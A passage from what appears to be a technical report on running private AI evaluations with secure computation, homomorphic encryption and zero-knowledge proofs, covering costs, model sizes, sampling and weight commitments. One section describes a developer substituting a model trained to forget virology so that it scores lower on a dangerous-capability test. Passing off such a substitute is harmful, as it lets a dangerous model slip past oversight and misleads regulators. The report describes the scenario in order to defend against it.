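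GPUs help much less when the developer and the institute don't want a dealer. Ma and colleagues tried to run two systems, BOLT and BumbleBee, that combine two-party computation with homomorphic encryption (HE) instead of using keys from a dealer. BOLT ran only on CPUs and took five to six minutes for one 128-token input to BERT, with 58 GB of traffic. BumbleBee took almost five minutes on CPUs, and its GPU version failed to compile. These results reflect the state of the software as much as the protocols, but an evaluator would have to use existing software.

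### Custom chips for garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

Computer architects have also designed accelerators for older MPC techniques. These include HAAC, for garbled circuits, and Ironman, for oblivious transfer. Ironman computes close to the memory to reduce the time spent moving data within the machine. HAAC and Ironman are research designs, not products that an evaluator could buy. Building such an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip that its owner can rewire after manufacture, avoids paying for a production run.

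A chip for garbled circuits would prepare and decrypt the tables for logic gates faster. This would help where the software is too slow to fill the network connection, as in Liu and colleagues' tests, but only until the connection is full. The standard method sends 32 bytes for each AND gate. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes about 4,000 such gates, or about 130 KB, whereas two parties with a Beaver triple send each other 32 bytes in total. An accelerator would not change this ratio, so garbled circuits would remain a poor choice for the matrix products in a language model.

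Faster oblivious transfer could be more useful for AI evaluation, because the developer and the institute can use it to make Beaver triples without a dealer. Better hardware could then save time and remove the need to trust a dealer. The online phase would still need the same number of rounds and the same amount of traffic.

### Faster networks and the speed of light

Network hardware has improved a lot. Huang and colleagues chose 50 GB/s (400 gigabits per second) as their fastest setting because it is comparable to the fastest dedicated connection Amazon sells. For batches of BERT-Base inputs sent over a long distance, raising the speed from 1 GB/s to 50 GB/s doubled the rate of share conversion and quadrupled the rate of FSS with key delivery included. A faster connection is therefore often a better investment than a faster GPU.

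Some network cards can also read a GPU's memory directly, which avoids copying the data through the computer's main memory. Smart network cards have their own processors, which could add up masked values as they arrive. Both save time at the two ends of the connection but don't shorten the time data takes to travel between them. If better cards saved 20 microseconds on each of the roughly 2,500 round trips that share conversion needs for one BERT-Base input, they would save 0.05 seconds out of about three minutes.

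Such cards might save more energy than time. Huang and colleagues found that the CPU draws a lot of power while the parties exchange messages, even though it has little to do. They consider improving the CPU side as important for energy efficiency as faster GPUs or networks.

Stockholm and Seoul are about 7,400 kilometres apart. At the 200 kilometres per millisecond that light covers in optical fibre, a message and its reply need at least

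2 × 7,400 / 200 = 74 milliseconds.

The actual round trip in Seo and colleagues' experiment took about 250 milliseconds, because real cables take detours and routers add delays. A perfectly straight cable would cut that time by about 70%, but 2,500 round trips would still take about three minutes. Even in a straight line through a vacuum, where light is about 50% faster, they would take about two minutes.

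Operators have little reason to build such a cable for MPC. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found long-distance delay has improved only slowly because of these physical limits and the cost of new infrastructure.

### Homomorphic encryption on GPUs

Homomorphic encryption spends nearly all of its time on computation, so it gains more from faster chips than any other method.

*Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs language models on encrypted text, using several GPUs at once. The table shows how long the software takes to process 128 tokens. For Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the time covers reading the prompt and producing the first token of the answer.

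| Model | One A100 | One B200 | Eight B200s | Ordinary run, one B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 66.1 s | 28.3 s | 8.8 s | 0.005 s |
| Llama3-8B | 555 s | 241 s | 43 s | 0.02 s |

Even on eight of Nvidia's B200 data centre GPUs, running Llama3-8B encrypted takes about 2,000 times as long as running it unencrypted on one. But the model can answer a multiple-choice question with its first token alone. At this speed, a test with 322 questions of up to 128 tokens each would take just under four hours, and it would not need a dealer or a fast connection.

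Most of the recent progress came from software. An earlier system took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on one A100, while Cerium takes 66.1 seconds on the same chip, making it about nine times faster. Moving Cerium from the A100 to the B200, which is two generations newer, made it only 2.3 times faster.

Memory was the biggest obstacle. HE software has to convert the model's weights into large polynomials before it can multiply them with encrypted data, and these would take 1.5 TB for BERT-Base and 112 TB for Llama3-8B. Jayashankar and colleagues arrange the weights in patterns that repeat at regular intervals. After conversion, the polynomials contain long runs of identical values, and the software needs to store the value in each run only once. This shrinks the weights to 16.6 GB for BERT-Base and 982 GB for Llama3-8B without losing precision. The larger model still doesn't fit in the GPUs'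 memory, so the software fetches each layer's weights from the computer's main memory before it needs them.

Bootstrapping, which refreshes encrypted numbers, also takes a lot of time. HE allows only a limited number of multiplications before a number needs refreshing. BERT-Base needs 997 refreshes per input and Llama3-8B needs 5,890. One refresh takes 14.5 milliseconds on a single B200, so bootstrapping takes about half of the 28.3 seconds for BERT-Base.

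As with FSS, how the software divides the work among GPU programs also matters. Many HE operations last only 5 to 10 microseconds, about as long as starting a GPU program takes. Cerium merges these operations automatically, which made a set of test programs 2.9 times faster on average. It also gives the GPU a complete schedule in advance, which saved roughly another 10%.

Eight GPUs working on one BERT-Base input are only about three times as fast as one GPU. An institute with hundreds of questions would get through them faster by giving each GPU a different question. Eight B200s could then process about 1,000 inputs per hour instead of about 400. Using share conversion, Huang and colleagues' two older GPUs processed about 500 per hour over a 1 GB/s connection and about 1,000 at 50 GB/s. HE is therefore already competitive with MPC in speed for someone who can afford the chips.

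Cerium still has important gaps. Jayashankar and colleagues leave generating further tokens to future work, because the attention cache of encrypted intermediate results is hard to store and move efficiently. Cerium matched BERT-Base's ordinary accuracy of 69.3% on one language test, but the limit on input length ruled out standard benchmarks for Llama3-8B, so they checked that model only on multiple-choice questions. They also assume that the developer follows the protocol.

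### Dedicated encryption chips

A chip built only for HE should be faster than a GPU, but most of the evidence comes from simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium on eight B200s with projected figures for three published chip designs, since nobody has measured those designs on finished chips. Cerium matched CraterLake, but was up to 2.3 times slower than ARK and up to 4.4 times slower than Cinnamon, a design that uses several chips. Jayashankar and colleagues add that these designs can't run a model as large as Llama3-8B because they can't fetch data from outside their own memory while running.

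Intel has a working chip, Heracles, which it demonstrated in early 2026. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use* describes it as the product of a five-year programme. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, Heracles was 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Intel server processor at the mathematical operations used in homomorphic encryption.

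These figures are hard to compare with Cerium's because they cover individual operations rather than a whole model and use a CPU as the baseline. One of Intel's demonstrations checked a digitally cast vote, which takes far less computation than running a language model. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls Heracles a proof of concept rather than an already useful chip.

Companies are also trying to make HE easier to use. In October 2026, Niobium released applications for its HE cloud service, including one that searches a database without revealing the query (Niobium, 2026). Google develops HEIR, a compiler that converts ordinary programs into ones that work on encrypted data. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes the four models in Google's latest announcement as small but nontrivial. An institute that wanted to test a large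 language model with HE would probably still need specialists to adapt the software.

### If chips keep improving faster than networks

Huang and colleagues projected what would happen if computation improved up to 100 times as much as communication. They started from their results for batches of 128 on a connection with a 70-millisecond round trip and 1 GB/s of bandwidth. As computation improves, HE catches up with MPC. At a factor of 100, HE still has difficulty matching the online phase of FSS. FSS including key delivery is then the slowest method.

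The rounds, traffic and computing time inferred from their measurements give similar results for BERT-Base. The table shows the approximate time per input with today's chips and with chips 100 times as fast, on connections of 1 and 50 GB/s, both with a round-trip time of 70 milliseconds.

| Method | Today's chips, 1 GB/s | Today's chips, 50 GB/s | Chips 100× faster, 1 GB/s | Chips 100× faster, 50 GB/s |
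|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share conversion, total | 7.1 s | 3.6 s | 5.0 s | 1.5 s |
| FSS, keys ready | 2.3 s | 1.3 s | 1.2 s | 0.3 s |
| FSS, total | 24 s | 5.9 s | 19 s | 0.7 s |
| HE | 149 s | 149 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |

For share conversion and FSS with key delivery, a connection 50 times as fast helps more than chips 100 times as fast. HE benefits only from the faster chips. Cerium has already achieved part of that improvement. It takes 28.3 seconds on one B200, whereas Huang and colleagues estimated 149 seconds for older software on an older GPU.

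With both upgrades, share conversion takes 1.5 seconds per input, and almost all of this is network delay, even in batches of 128. Batching doesn't help with a single long answer, because every token would need its own sequence of hundreds or thousands of round trips. Faster chips wouldn't shorten any of these trips.

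## Which evaluations fit within the limits, and which are blocked?

MPC can handle tests that need one forward pass per question, probably even for models with tens of billions of parameters, if the parties can handle the data transfer. Tests in which the model writes long answers need far more resources, and repeating a model's training is not feasible. These conclusions rest partly on extrapolation, because nobody has published a fully protected run of a model close in size to the leading ones.

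### How large a model has anyone run?

Das and colleagues recorded the largest model that each of 62 systems ran. The record rose from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, when Gupta and colleagues ran Llama2-13B with Sigma. Nobody has beaten that record since, and comparable systems from 2025 and 2026 reached only 7 or 8 billion. Meanwhile, public models passed a trillion parameters, almost 80 times the record.

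Even this record would be lower under any single set of conditions, because the systems behind it worked under different ones. The 2022 system used two parties, and its results include all the overhead. PUMA, from 2023, needs three servers that don't collude. Sigma needs a dealer, and its main results exclude the keys.

Das and colleagues left out two larger models. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-parameter model but encrypted only part of it. CryptoMoE ran a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks, called experts. The model uses about 2.8 billion parameters per token, fewer than an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

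Large models that use this design therefore need less computation than their parameter counts suggest. This reduction is harder to keep under MPC because the choice of experts depends on the secret question. As with any other branch in a program, the simplest way to hide the choice is to run all the experts, which eliminates the reduction.

The systems are also hard to compare. Among the 1,891 possible pairs of 62 systems, Das and colleagues found only one whose published results a reader can compare directly. Only 395 pairs ran the same kind of workload. Of those, 277 also matched in faithfulness to the original model, and 58 of these also protected the same secrets, assumed the same adversary and counted overhead the same way. The one comparable pair, NEXUS and Euston, qualifies because one team reimplemented the other's system, but the two papers still differ in which overheads they count.

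Missing information explains only part of this. When Das and colleagues assumed that every unreported detail matched, the number of comparable pairs rose to just 93. An institute therefore can't choose the fastest system from published tables and would have to test the candidates itself.

### What would a larger model cost?

Das and colleagues also projected the resources four systems would need for models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. Sigma and PUMA use secret shares, NEXUS uses only homomorphic encryption (HE), and *BumbleBee* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. The published figures are for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

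| System | Conditions | Published | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Dealer; time excludes keys | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB of traffic, 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, 58 GB, 1.4 TB of keys | 384 s, 188 GB, 4.9 TB of keys |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
| NEXUS, per input in a batch of 32 | HE on four GPUs | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
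| NEXUS, single input | HE on four GPUs | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

Gupta and colleagues had published results for models of many sizes, so Das and colleagues could fit a curve to them. They assumed that cost grows in proportion to Pᵝ, where P is the number of parameters. For the keys, β is 0.72, which gives

419 GB × (70 / 13)^0.72 ≈ 1.4 TB.

The exponent is below 1 because the number of weights in a layer grows faster than the number of values that pass through it. Doubling the width of a layer quadruples its weights but only doubles the number of values that the parties have to mask and compare. To check the method, Das and colleagues fitted the curve to smaller models and used it to predict the results for the 13-billion-parameter one. The predictions were within 7.7% for time, 2.5% for traffic and 5.3% for keys.

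The other systems had results for only one large model, so their projections rely on general rules, such as that computation grows in proportion to P. When projecting from 7 to 70 billion parameters, using an exponent of 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1 changes the result by a factor of about 1.6. The choice of rule matters more for traffic. In the table, PUMA's traffic grows in proportion to P, from 2.1 to 21 GB, while BumbleBee's grows with the square root of P. The square-root rule would give PUMA less than 7 GB.

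A model with 70 billion parameters is also five times as large as the largest one measured, and one with 405 billion is 31 times as large. As Das and colleagues acknowledge, a fitted curve can't predict a sudden change, such as a model no longer fitting in memory. This could easily happen with Sigma, because the machines Gupta and colleagues used had 1 TB of memory each, and the keys for a single input at 70 billion parameters are projected to need more than that.

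Some of the starting figures are uncertain too. Lu and colleagues report that BumbleBee takes about 8 minutes per token for LLaMA-7B, but Das and colleagues use a figure of almost 14 minutes (832 seconds), and Dong and colleagues, who built PUMA, report more than 13 minutes. The projections are therefore more useful as orders of magnitude than as predicted running times.

### A pass over a question is not a generated token

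The rows of the table measure different things. Sigma's figures are for one pass over a 128-token input, and PUMA's are for generating one token after an eight-token prompt. When a model generates text normally, the attention cache lets it process only the newest token at each step, which takes much less work than a pass over the whole text.

PUMA doesn't seem to have used this shortcut. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the first output token took 0.91 GB of traffic with a four-token prompt and 1.79 GB with an eight-token prompt. The second output token after the eight-token prompt, when the text was nine tokens long, took another 2.06 GB. Each case took about 0.23 GB per token of text, as if PUMA processed the whole text again every time. If so, the traffic per generated token rises with the length of the text, and the table shows it only for a very short text.

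The same mismatch affects comparisons with ordinary runs. Das and colleagues conclude that private inference at 70 billion parameters is three to five orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary run, which takes tens of milliseconds per token. But Gupta and colleagues found it only 73 times slower for a model with seven billion parameters, because they compared a complete pass under Sigma (27 seconds) with a complete ordinary pass (0.37 seconds).

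### Three obstacles that remain

Das and colleagues believe that protocol changes alone can't overcome three obstacles: key size, bandwidth, and dependence on batching.

Delivering Sigma's keys for one input at 70 billion parameters would take about 20 minutes at 9.4 gigabits per second, far longer than the 115 seconds of online computation. Gupta and colleagues measured a similar gap on the smaller Llama2-7B. Generating the keys took 20 seconds, delivering them took 217 seconds and running the model online took 23 seconds, for a total of 11 times the online time.

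Dong and colleagues' main criticism of Sigma is the size of the keys its dealer must deliver. They calculate that for BERT-Base, delivering the keys to both parties adds 53 seconds at 5 gigabits per second, and that the keys are almost five times as large as all of PUMA's traffic. PUMA needs no dealer, but its online phase is much slower.

Slow connections rule out all the interactive systems. At 100 megabits per second, sending the projected 18 to 58 GB would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the chips were.

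HE avoids most of this traffic, but NEXUS gets down to 7.6 minutes per input only by processing 32 inputs together. One input on its own would take four hours.

### What could an institute afford?

The cost of a test is roughly the cost of one input multiplied by the number of inputs. For 5,000 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens each, Sigma's projected figures for a 70-billion-parameter model give:

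- 5,000 × 115 s = 575,000 s, or 6.7 days
- 5,000 × 58 GB = 290 TB of traffic
- 5,000 × 1.4 TB = 7,000 TB of keys.

The next table applies the same method to other evaluations. Every row assumes a 70-billion-parameter model, except the first row and the one for searching training data. The times are for one pair of machines and exclude key delivery. The estimates for written answers and agents are optimistic, for reasons explained below.

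| Evaluation | Time | Traffic | Keys | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier, 1,000 items | 29 min | 1 TB | 17 TB | Yes |
| 322 multiple-choice questions | 10 h | 19 TB | 450 TB | Yes, with effort |
| 5,000 multiple-choice questions | 6.7 days | 290 TB | 7,000 TB | With a large budget |
| The same questions with an activation probe | 6.7 days | 290 TB | 7,000 TB | With a large budget |
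| One written answer of 10,000 tokens | 2.5 h + delay | 4.5 TB | 110 TB | Perhaps, with new software |
| 322 such answers | 33 days + delay | 1,500 TB | 35,000 TB | No |
| One agent task of a million tokens | 10 days + delay | 450 TB | 11,000 TB | No |
| Search of training data for copied questions | About a day | 6.4 TB | None | Yes |
| Repeating training on 10 trillion tokens | 850,000 years | 14 billion TB | 330 billion TB | No |

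Small classifiers are clearly feasible. The first row uses Gupta and colleagues' figures for BERT-Base, which takes 1.72 seconds and about 1 GB of traffic per input. Delivering the keys would take about four hours on their network. They also report that an earlier system runs VGG16, an image classifier, in about half a second per photograph, so a private test of 10,000 photographs would take less than an hour and a half.

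### Time can shrink, but traffic can't

With 100 pairs of machines working in parallel, the 5,000 multiple-choice questions would take 1.6 hours instead of 6.7 days. The parties would still exchange 290 TB and use up 7,000 TB of keys.

Sending those keys would take 69 days over a single connection of 9.4 gigabits per second, or 17 hours over 100 such connections. At the $0.02 per gigabyte that Huang and colleagues assumed, sending the keys would cost $140,000 and the online traffic would cost $5,800. The dealer could instead ship the keys on 350 hard drives of 20 TB each. Dong and colleagues read Sigma's key sizes as per party. If that is right, all the figures above for the keys would double.

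A test with 322 questions, the size of the Virology Capabilities Test, would use 450 TB of keys. Moving them over one connection would cost about $9,000 and take four and a half days. A government could pay this for an important test, but it would probably look for something cheaper.

HE might need even fewer resources. Cerium, the GPU software described earlier, ran Llama3-8B in 241 seconds on one B200. If this time scaled linearly with parameter count, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 35 minutes per question, and 5,000 questions would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, with no dealer and little traffic. Nobody has tried this, though, and the prepared weights might take up more than 8 TB.

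Time and traffic grow faster than the length of the question. When Gupta and colleagues increased the input to GPT-2 eightfold, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, the time rose 14-fold, from 1.5 to 21.4 seconds, and traffic rose 19-fold, from 0.82 to 15.95 GB. A question that includes several pages of laboratory notes could therefore require as much time and traffic as a dozen short ones.

### Written reasoning and agents

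Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and often do much better this way. A test that allows only a single pass could therefore underestimate what the model can do, which is a serious weakness in a test for dangerous capabilities.

Parallel machines don't help much with one long answer. At the projected speeds, a 10,000-token answer would take about six months with PUMA and more than two and a half years with BumbleBee. Sigma's published results don't include generation with an attention cache.

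The table assumes that someone adds a cache to Sigma and that each new token then takes 1/128 of the resources needed for a pass over 128 tokens. This gives 0.9 seconds, 0.45 GB of traffic and 11 GB of keys per token. The assumption is optimistic because later tokens must attend to more earlier tokens, which takes more resources.

Network delay adds further time. Sigma needs about 450 round trips for the 12 layers of BERT-Base. At that rate per layer, a model with 80 layers, which is typical at 70 billion parameters, would need about 3,000 per token. With a 70-millisecond round trip, the parties would wait 210 seconds for each token and 24 days for the whole answer. If their machines were in neighbouring buildings, the delay for the whole answer would be less than an hour.

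An institute could generate the answers to many questions in parallel so that they share the delay, but each answer would still add to the amount of key data. The keys for 322 answers of 10,000 tokens each would total 35,000 TB and cost about $700,000 to transfer.

Agent evaluations, in which the model uses tools to complete a long task, are even harder. A task of a million tokens would use 11,000 TB of keys even under the optimistic assumption. Many of these tokens are input, such as files and program output, which the model can process together. But if the model wrote a tenth of the million tokens, the delay over a long distance would be eight months.

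The institute would also have to run the tools on its own machine and see each command as the model produced it, so the developer would have to let the institute read far more than a final score.

### Looking inside the model

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, for example to detect whether the model is being deceptive. Under MPC, the parties already hold these values as shares, so a probe adds very little work.

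The simplest kind of probe multiplies a vector by a list of weights and adds up the results. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, each party would send about 130 KB if the probe's weights are also secret, compared with 58 GB for the forward pass. A probe that reads a layer halfway through the model could halve the total work, because the parties could stop the forward pass there.

But the institute would first have to train the probe. Training on 1,000 labelled examples would take another 1,000 passes, or 32 hours and 1,400 TB of keys. The developer could train it outside MPC on harmless examples, but then the institute would have to trust the developer's probe. The parties should reveal only the probe's result, because an institute that reads many raw internal values could learn a lot about the weights.

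### Checking the training data

An institute can check a model's training data for exact copies of its secret questions without running the model. The developer cuts its data into blocks of 50 tokens, and the institute lists every 50-token stretch of its questions. The two sides then compare these using a private matching protocol like the one LinkedIn used for member IDs. Any copied passage of at least 99 tokens contains a complete block, wherever the blocks begin.

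A dataset of 10 trillion tokens has 200 billion blocks. At 32 bytes per encrypted block, the developer would send 6.4 TB. If each encryption took 50 microseconds, 100 processor cores could finish in 28 hours. The search would miss paraphrases and translations.

Searching by meaning is much harder, because a classifier would have to process every document under MPC. At BERT-Base's speed, processing 10 trillion tokens would take one pair of machines about 4,300 years. Classifying a random sample of 10,000 passages would take under five hours, but the sample would easily miss rare material. Even if the classifier found nothing in it, the full dataset could still contain more than 20 million relevant passages.

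Repeating a model's training under secure computation is impossible, because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model and covers trillions of tokens. Spot-checking the training this way isn't realistic either, since even a single step on 4 million tokens would take one pair of machines about four months and use 130,000 TB of keys.

### Asking fewer questions

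The simplest way to save is to ask a random sample of the questions. For a model with an accuracy of p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

It is largest when p is 50%:

| Questions | Margin of error | Time | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 3.2 h | 140 TB |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 16 h | 700 TB |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 32 h | 1,400 TB |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | 6.7 days | 7,000 TB |

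Asking 500 questions instead of 5,000 cuts the amount of secure computation by 90% but makes the margin of error about three times as wide. That is precise enough to tell whether a model scores closer to 30% or 60%, but not to reliably show whether a model that scores 52% is above a 50% threshold.

The institute can choose a better sample by first running open models on its own machines, which keeps the questions private. Suppose these runs suggest that the model being evaluated will get 95% of 3,000 easy questions right and half of the other 2,000. If about 300 of the 500 sampled questions come from the harder group, and the institute weights each group's score by its share of the 5,000 questions, the margin of error falls from 3.7 to 2.9 points. A simple random sample would need about 800 questions to reach the same margin.

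Sampling works badly for rare behaviour. If a model refuses 500 out of 500 dangerous requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 requests would take about 30,000 requests without a failure. Those requests would need 42,000 TB of keys, even if a single pass were enough to judge each request.

### Protecting only part of the model

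FLUTE reached 70 billion parameters by encrypting only part of the transformer. Das and colleagues left FLUTE out of their record because partial encryption gives a weaker guarantee. In an evaluation, if the developer runs the unprotected layers, it sees internal values that depend on the questions, and if the institute runs them, it sees some of the weights.

The developer could also retrain the model so that less of the computation runs under MPC. *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) describes a method called Marill, which uses fine-tuning (further training) to move resource-intensive operations outside the protocol. According to the paper, this does not weaken the protocol's security. Marill could make a private chat service cheaper, but an institute would again be evaluating a different model from the one the developer plans to release.

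Other systems give up cryptographic guarantees for speed. Some shuffle the model's internal values and show them to a party that doesn't know the order. *PermLLM* (2024) uses random shuffling for the functions that are slow under MPC. According to its title, it runs inference "within 3 seconds" over a long-distance network. But Ritual's *Cascade*, an article about a rival system, reports an attack that broke PermLLM and two other shuffling schemes. Das and colleagues list other attacks that recovered the weights of shuffled models and the inputs to models split between machines.

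Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade*, instead divide the tokens of a prompt among several parties. They acknowledge that they trade cryptographic guarantees for speed, and they found that their system resists a generalised version of a recent attack and attacks based on machine learning. Such tests are weaker evidence than a security proof, because somebody may find a better attack later. To protect weights worth billions or questions about biological weapons, the parties would need stronger evidence.

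Some systems of this kind are also called "secure multi-party computation". *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim, 2024) splits a model's layers among servers without using secret shares. Llama 3.1 8B generated 0.7 to 4.3 tokens per second this way, hundreds of times faster than PUMA ran a model of similar size. But security requires that at least one server is honest and that the servers have no access to the part of the model that turns tokens into vectors. An evaluation also needs to hide its prompts from the developer, but this system hides them only from outside servers, because the model's owner controls the machine that receives the prompts.

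### Testing a smaller model, or only the score

The developer could let the institute test a smaller model from the same family. At 7 billion parameters, Sigma takes 23 seconds per question instead of a projected 115, and uses less than a fifth of the keys. If the small model does well on dangerous questions, the institute has reason to worry about the large one, but it learns little from a bad score, because larger models often succeed where smaller ones fail. A small model is more useful for a rehearsal, in which both sides check the software before the real test.

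Finally, the parties could use MPC only to mark the answers, as in the fairness checks described earlier. Comparing two lists of answers takes very little time even for 5,000 questions and a model with a trillion parameters. Tests that involve written reasoning or agent tasks would also become possible, as long as the final answers were easy to compare.

The developer would still see the questions, but this approach could suit a biology test in which only the answers are dangerous. The institute would keep the answer key secret, though it would have to trust the developer to enter the model's real answers.

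## What would the result prove, and what could still go wrong?

An MPC score proves that the agreed function gave that number when applied to whatever the parties entered. It doesn't prove that the developer entered the model it sells, or that the institute entered a good test.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can answer 200 of an institute's 322 virology questions. Before the test, the developer trains a copy of the model to forget virology, and this copy can answer only 90. The developer enters the copy's weights, and both sides follow every step of the protocol. The institute receives a score of 28%, although the model that customers get would have scored 62%.

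The institute can cheat in the same way. To make the model look dangerous, it can fill the test with textbook questions and announce that the model scored 95% in virology. To help the developer, it can enter an answer key full of mistakes, so that a capable model scores badly.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes how parties may change their inputs before an audit of private machine learning, by accident or on purpose. The audit then examines something other than the system in use.

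### Fixing the weights in advance

The repair starts with a commitment, a cryptographic value that binds the developer to some data without revealing it. A simple commitment is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the data together with a random number. The developer can later show what it committed to, but it can't find different data that match the commitment. An evaluation could use commitments as follows.

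1. The developer publishes its model's architecture and a commitment to the weights.
2. The institute chooses its questions and publishes a commitment to them.
3. Both sides enter their inputs as secret shares. Before running the model, they check under MPC that the shares match the commitments.
4. After the release, the developer shows that its public service uses the committed weights.

The third step is difficult because nobody can see the shared numbers. The parties could recompute the hash under MPC, but hashing takes many logic steps, which are slow on shares. When Lycklama and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 3.9 million parameters, one protected run took more than 30 hours over a long-distance network.

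Their own system, Arc, treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial. Take the weights 3, 5 and 2, and do all arithmetic modulo 101. The polynomial is

g(z) = 3z + 5z² + 2z³.

The developer commits to g and then enters its shares. The parties wait until then to pick a random point, say z = 10, and compute g(10) on the shares, which requires no messages. They then open the result, 2,530, which equals 5 modulo 101. The developer has to prove that the committed polynomial also gives 5 at z = 10. If it had entered a 4 instead of the 2, the shares would have given 86, and the proof would have failed.

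Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 3 of the 101 points. Arc uses a prime with about 250 binary digits, so the chance of missing a swap is negligible even with billions of weights. The developer also adds a random mask to the result, because g(10) alone would reveal some information about the weights.

Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc with three servers on models with 3,000 to 85 million parameters. For a single input, the checks took from a few seconds to a few minutes, at least ten times as long as running the model. But an evaluator would need to check the weights only once per test. Between 35% and 66% of the overhead came from converting the shares to the larger numbers that the polynomial needs, and this work grows in proportion to the number of weights. A check that takes a few minutes for 85 million parameters would therefore take several hours or more for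 seven billion.

The checks add very little time to longer computations. Fine-tuning the 85-million-parameter model on 2,500 examples under semi-honest MPC took 5.4 days, and Arc's checks added 11 minutes. Arc also rounds numbers exactly to avoid the security problem that Li and colleagues reported in 2023 with probabilistic truncation, which is common in other systems.

### Proving the result instead of computing it together

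A developer could also run the test on its own machine and provide a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) prefer this approach to MPC because the parties to an audit are assumed not to trust each other, and MPC that tolerates malicious parties requires sending a lot of data. They roughly estimate that training a small image classifier under such a protocol could require up to 5 petabytes of traffic, or $450,000 in transfer fees.

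In their system, ZKAudit, the developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. Anyone can then propose an audit function. The developer runs it on the committed data and weights, publishes the answer and proves that it is correct. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters, and on a small film recommender. They estimated these costs for renting the computers:

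| What the audit examines | Cost |
|---|---|
| Whether the recommender ranks a film suspiciously low, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Whether any of about 1,000 training images resembles a copyright holder's work | $108 |
| How recommendations would change if the developer had trained the model differently | $8,456 |

The last audit takes the most computation because the developer has to prove two complete training runs. Proving a single training step on one image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision, although checking the proof took only 10 milliseconds. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect tampering that occurred before the developer committed to the training data.

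Proving the output of a large language model is much harder. According to *DiFR* (2025), a general-purpose proof system took 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. zkLLM, a system designed for language models, took 803 seconds per forward pass for the 13-billion-parameter version. At one pass per token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on Llama-2-7B. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and keeps the proof for each part below 4 KB, but its attention proofs take longer as the model's vectors grow. Its tests covered vectors of up to 768 numbers, while large models use several thousand.

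*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest recent proof times, for a system designed for evaluation. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then chooses the test inputs, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. For a 512-token input, a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At 131 seconds per question, a single graphics chip could prove the results for 322 questions in about 12 hours. Committing to the 13-billion-parameter model would take another half hour, but the developer has to do this only once.

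These times are less certain than they look because Liang and colleagues measured the model's operations separately, on synthetic numbers, and added up the results. For the larger models, they also estimated part of the time from smaller measurements. Nobody has yet shown that a complete proof for a real 13-billion-parameter model takes 131 seconds.

The developer also sees the questions, but it can't adapt the model to them because it has already committed to the weights. This method therefore works well for harmless questions that the institute is willing to use once. If the questions are dangerous, or the institute wants to reuse them, it still needs to hide them. *Conan*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, combines the two approaches. A company commits to its model, proves in zero knowledge that the model is accurate, and then uses the committed model to answer customers' private queries.

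### Is it the model that customers use?

The commitment is of little use if the developer runs its public service on different weights. To address this, a regulator could sign the commitment after the evaluation. Lycklama and colleagues mention systems that then let customers verify that their answers came from the certified model. But if every answer needs its own proof, a chat service would need minutes of computing for each token.

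Random checks take much less work. Inspectors could use the service as ordinary customers, save the answers, and later ask the developer to prove that some of them came from the certified model. If the developer used other weights for 5% of queries, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. The inspectors would have to be indistinguishable from other customers, or the developer could reserve the certified model for them.

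Some checks are faster than a full proof. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes a few milliseconds to commit to a model's internal values and 12 milliseconds to verify a sample of them. But it examines only one path of neurons through the network, and each proof reveals the weights on that path, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret could not allow this check very often. Another option is an enclave that attests to the weights it has loaded.

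The public service's answers may also differ from those of the evaluated model, because MPC and zero-knowledge proofs work with fixed-point numbers, while public services normally use floating-point ones. Liang and colleagues, for example, prove results for a copy of the weights rounded to integers. The parties have to agree on an exact rule for deriving this copy from the original, and on how large a difference to accept between the service's answers and the proved ones.

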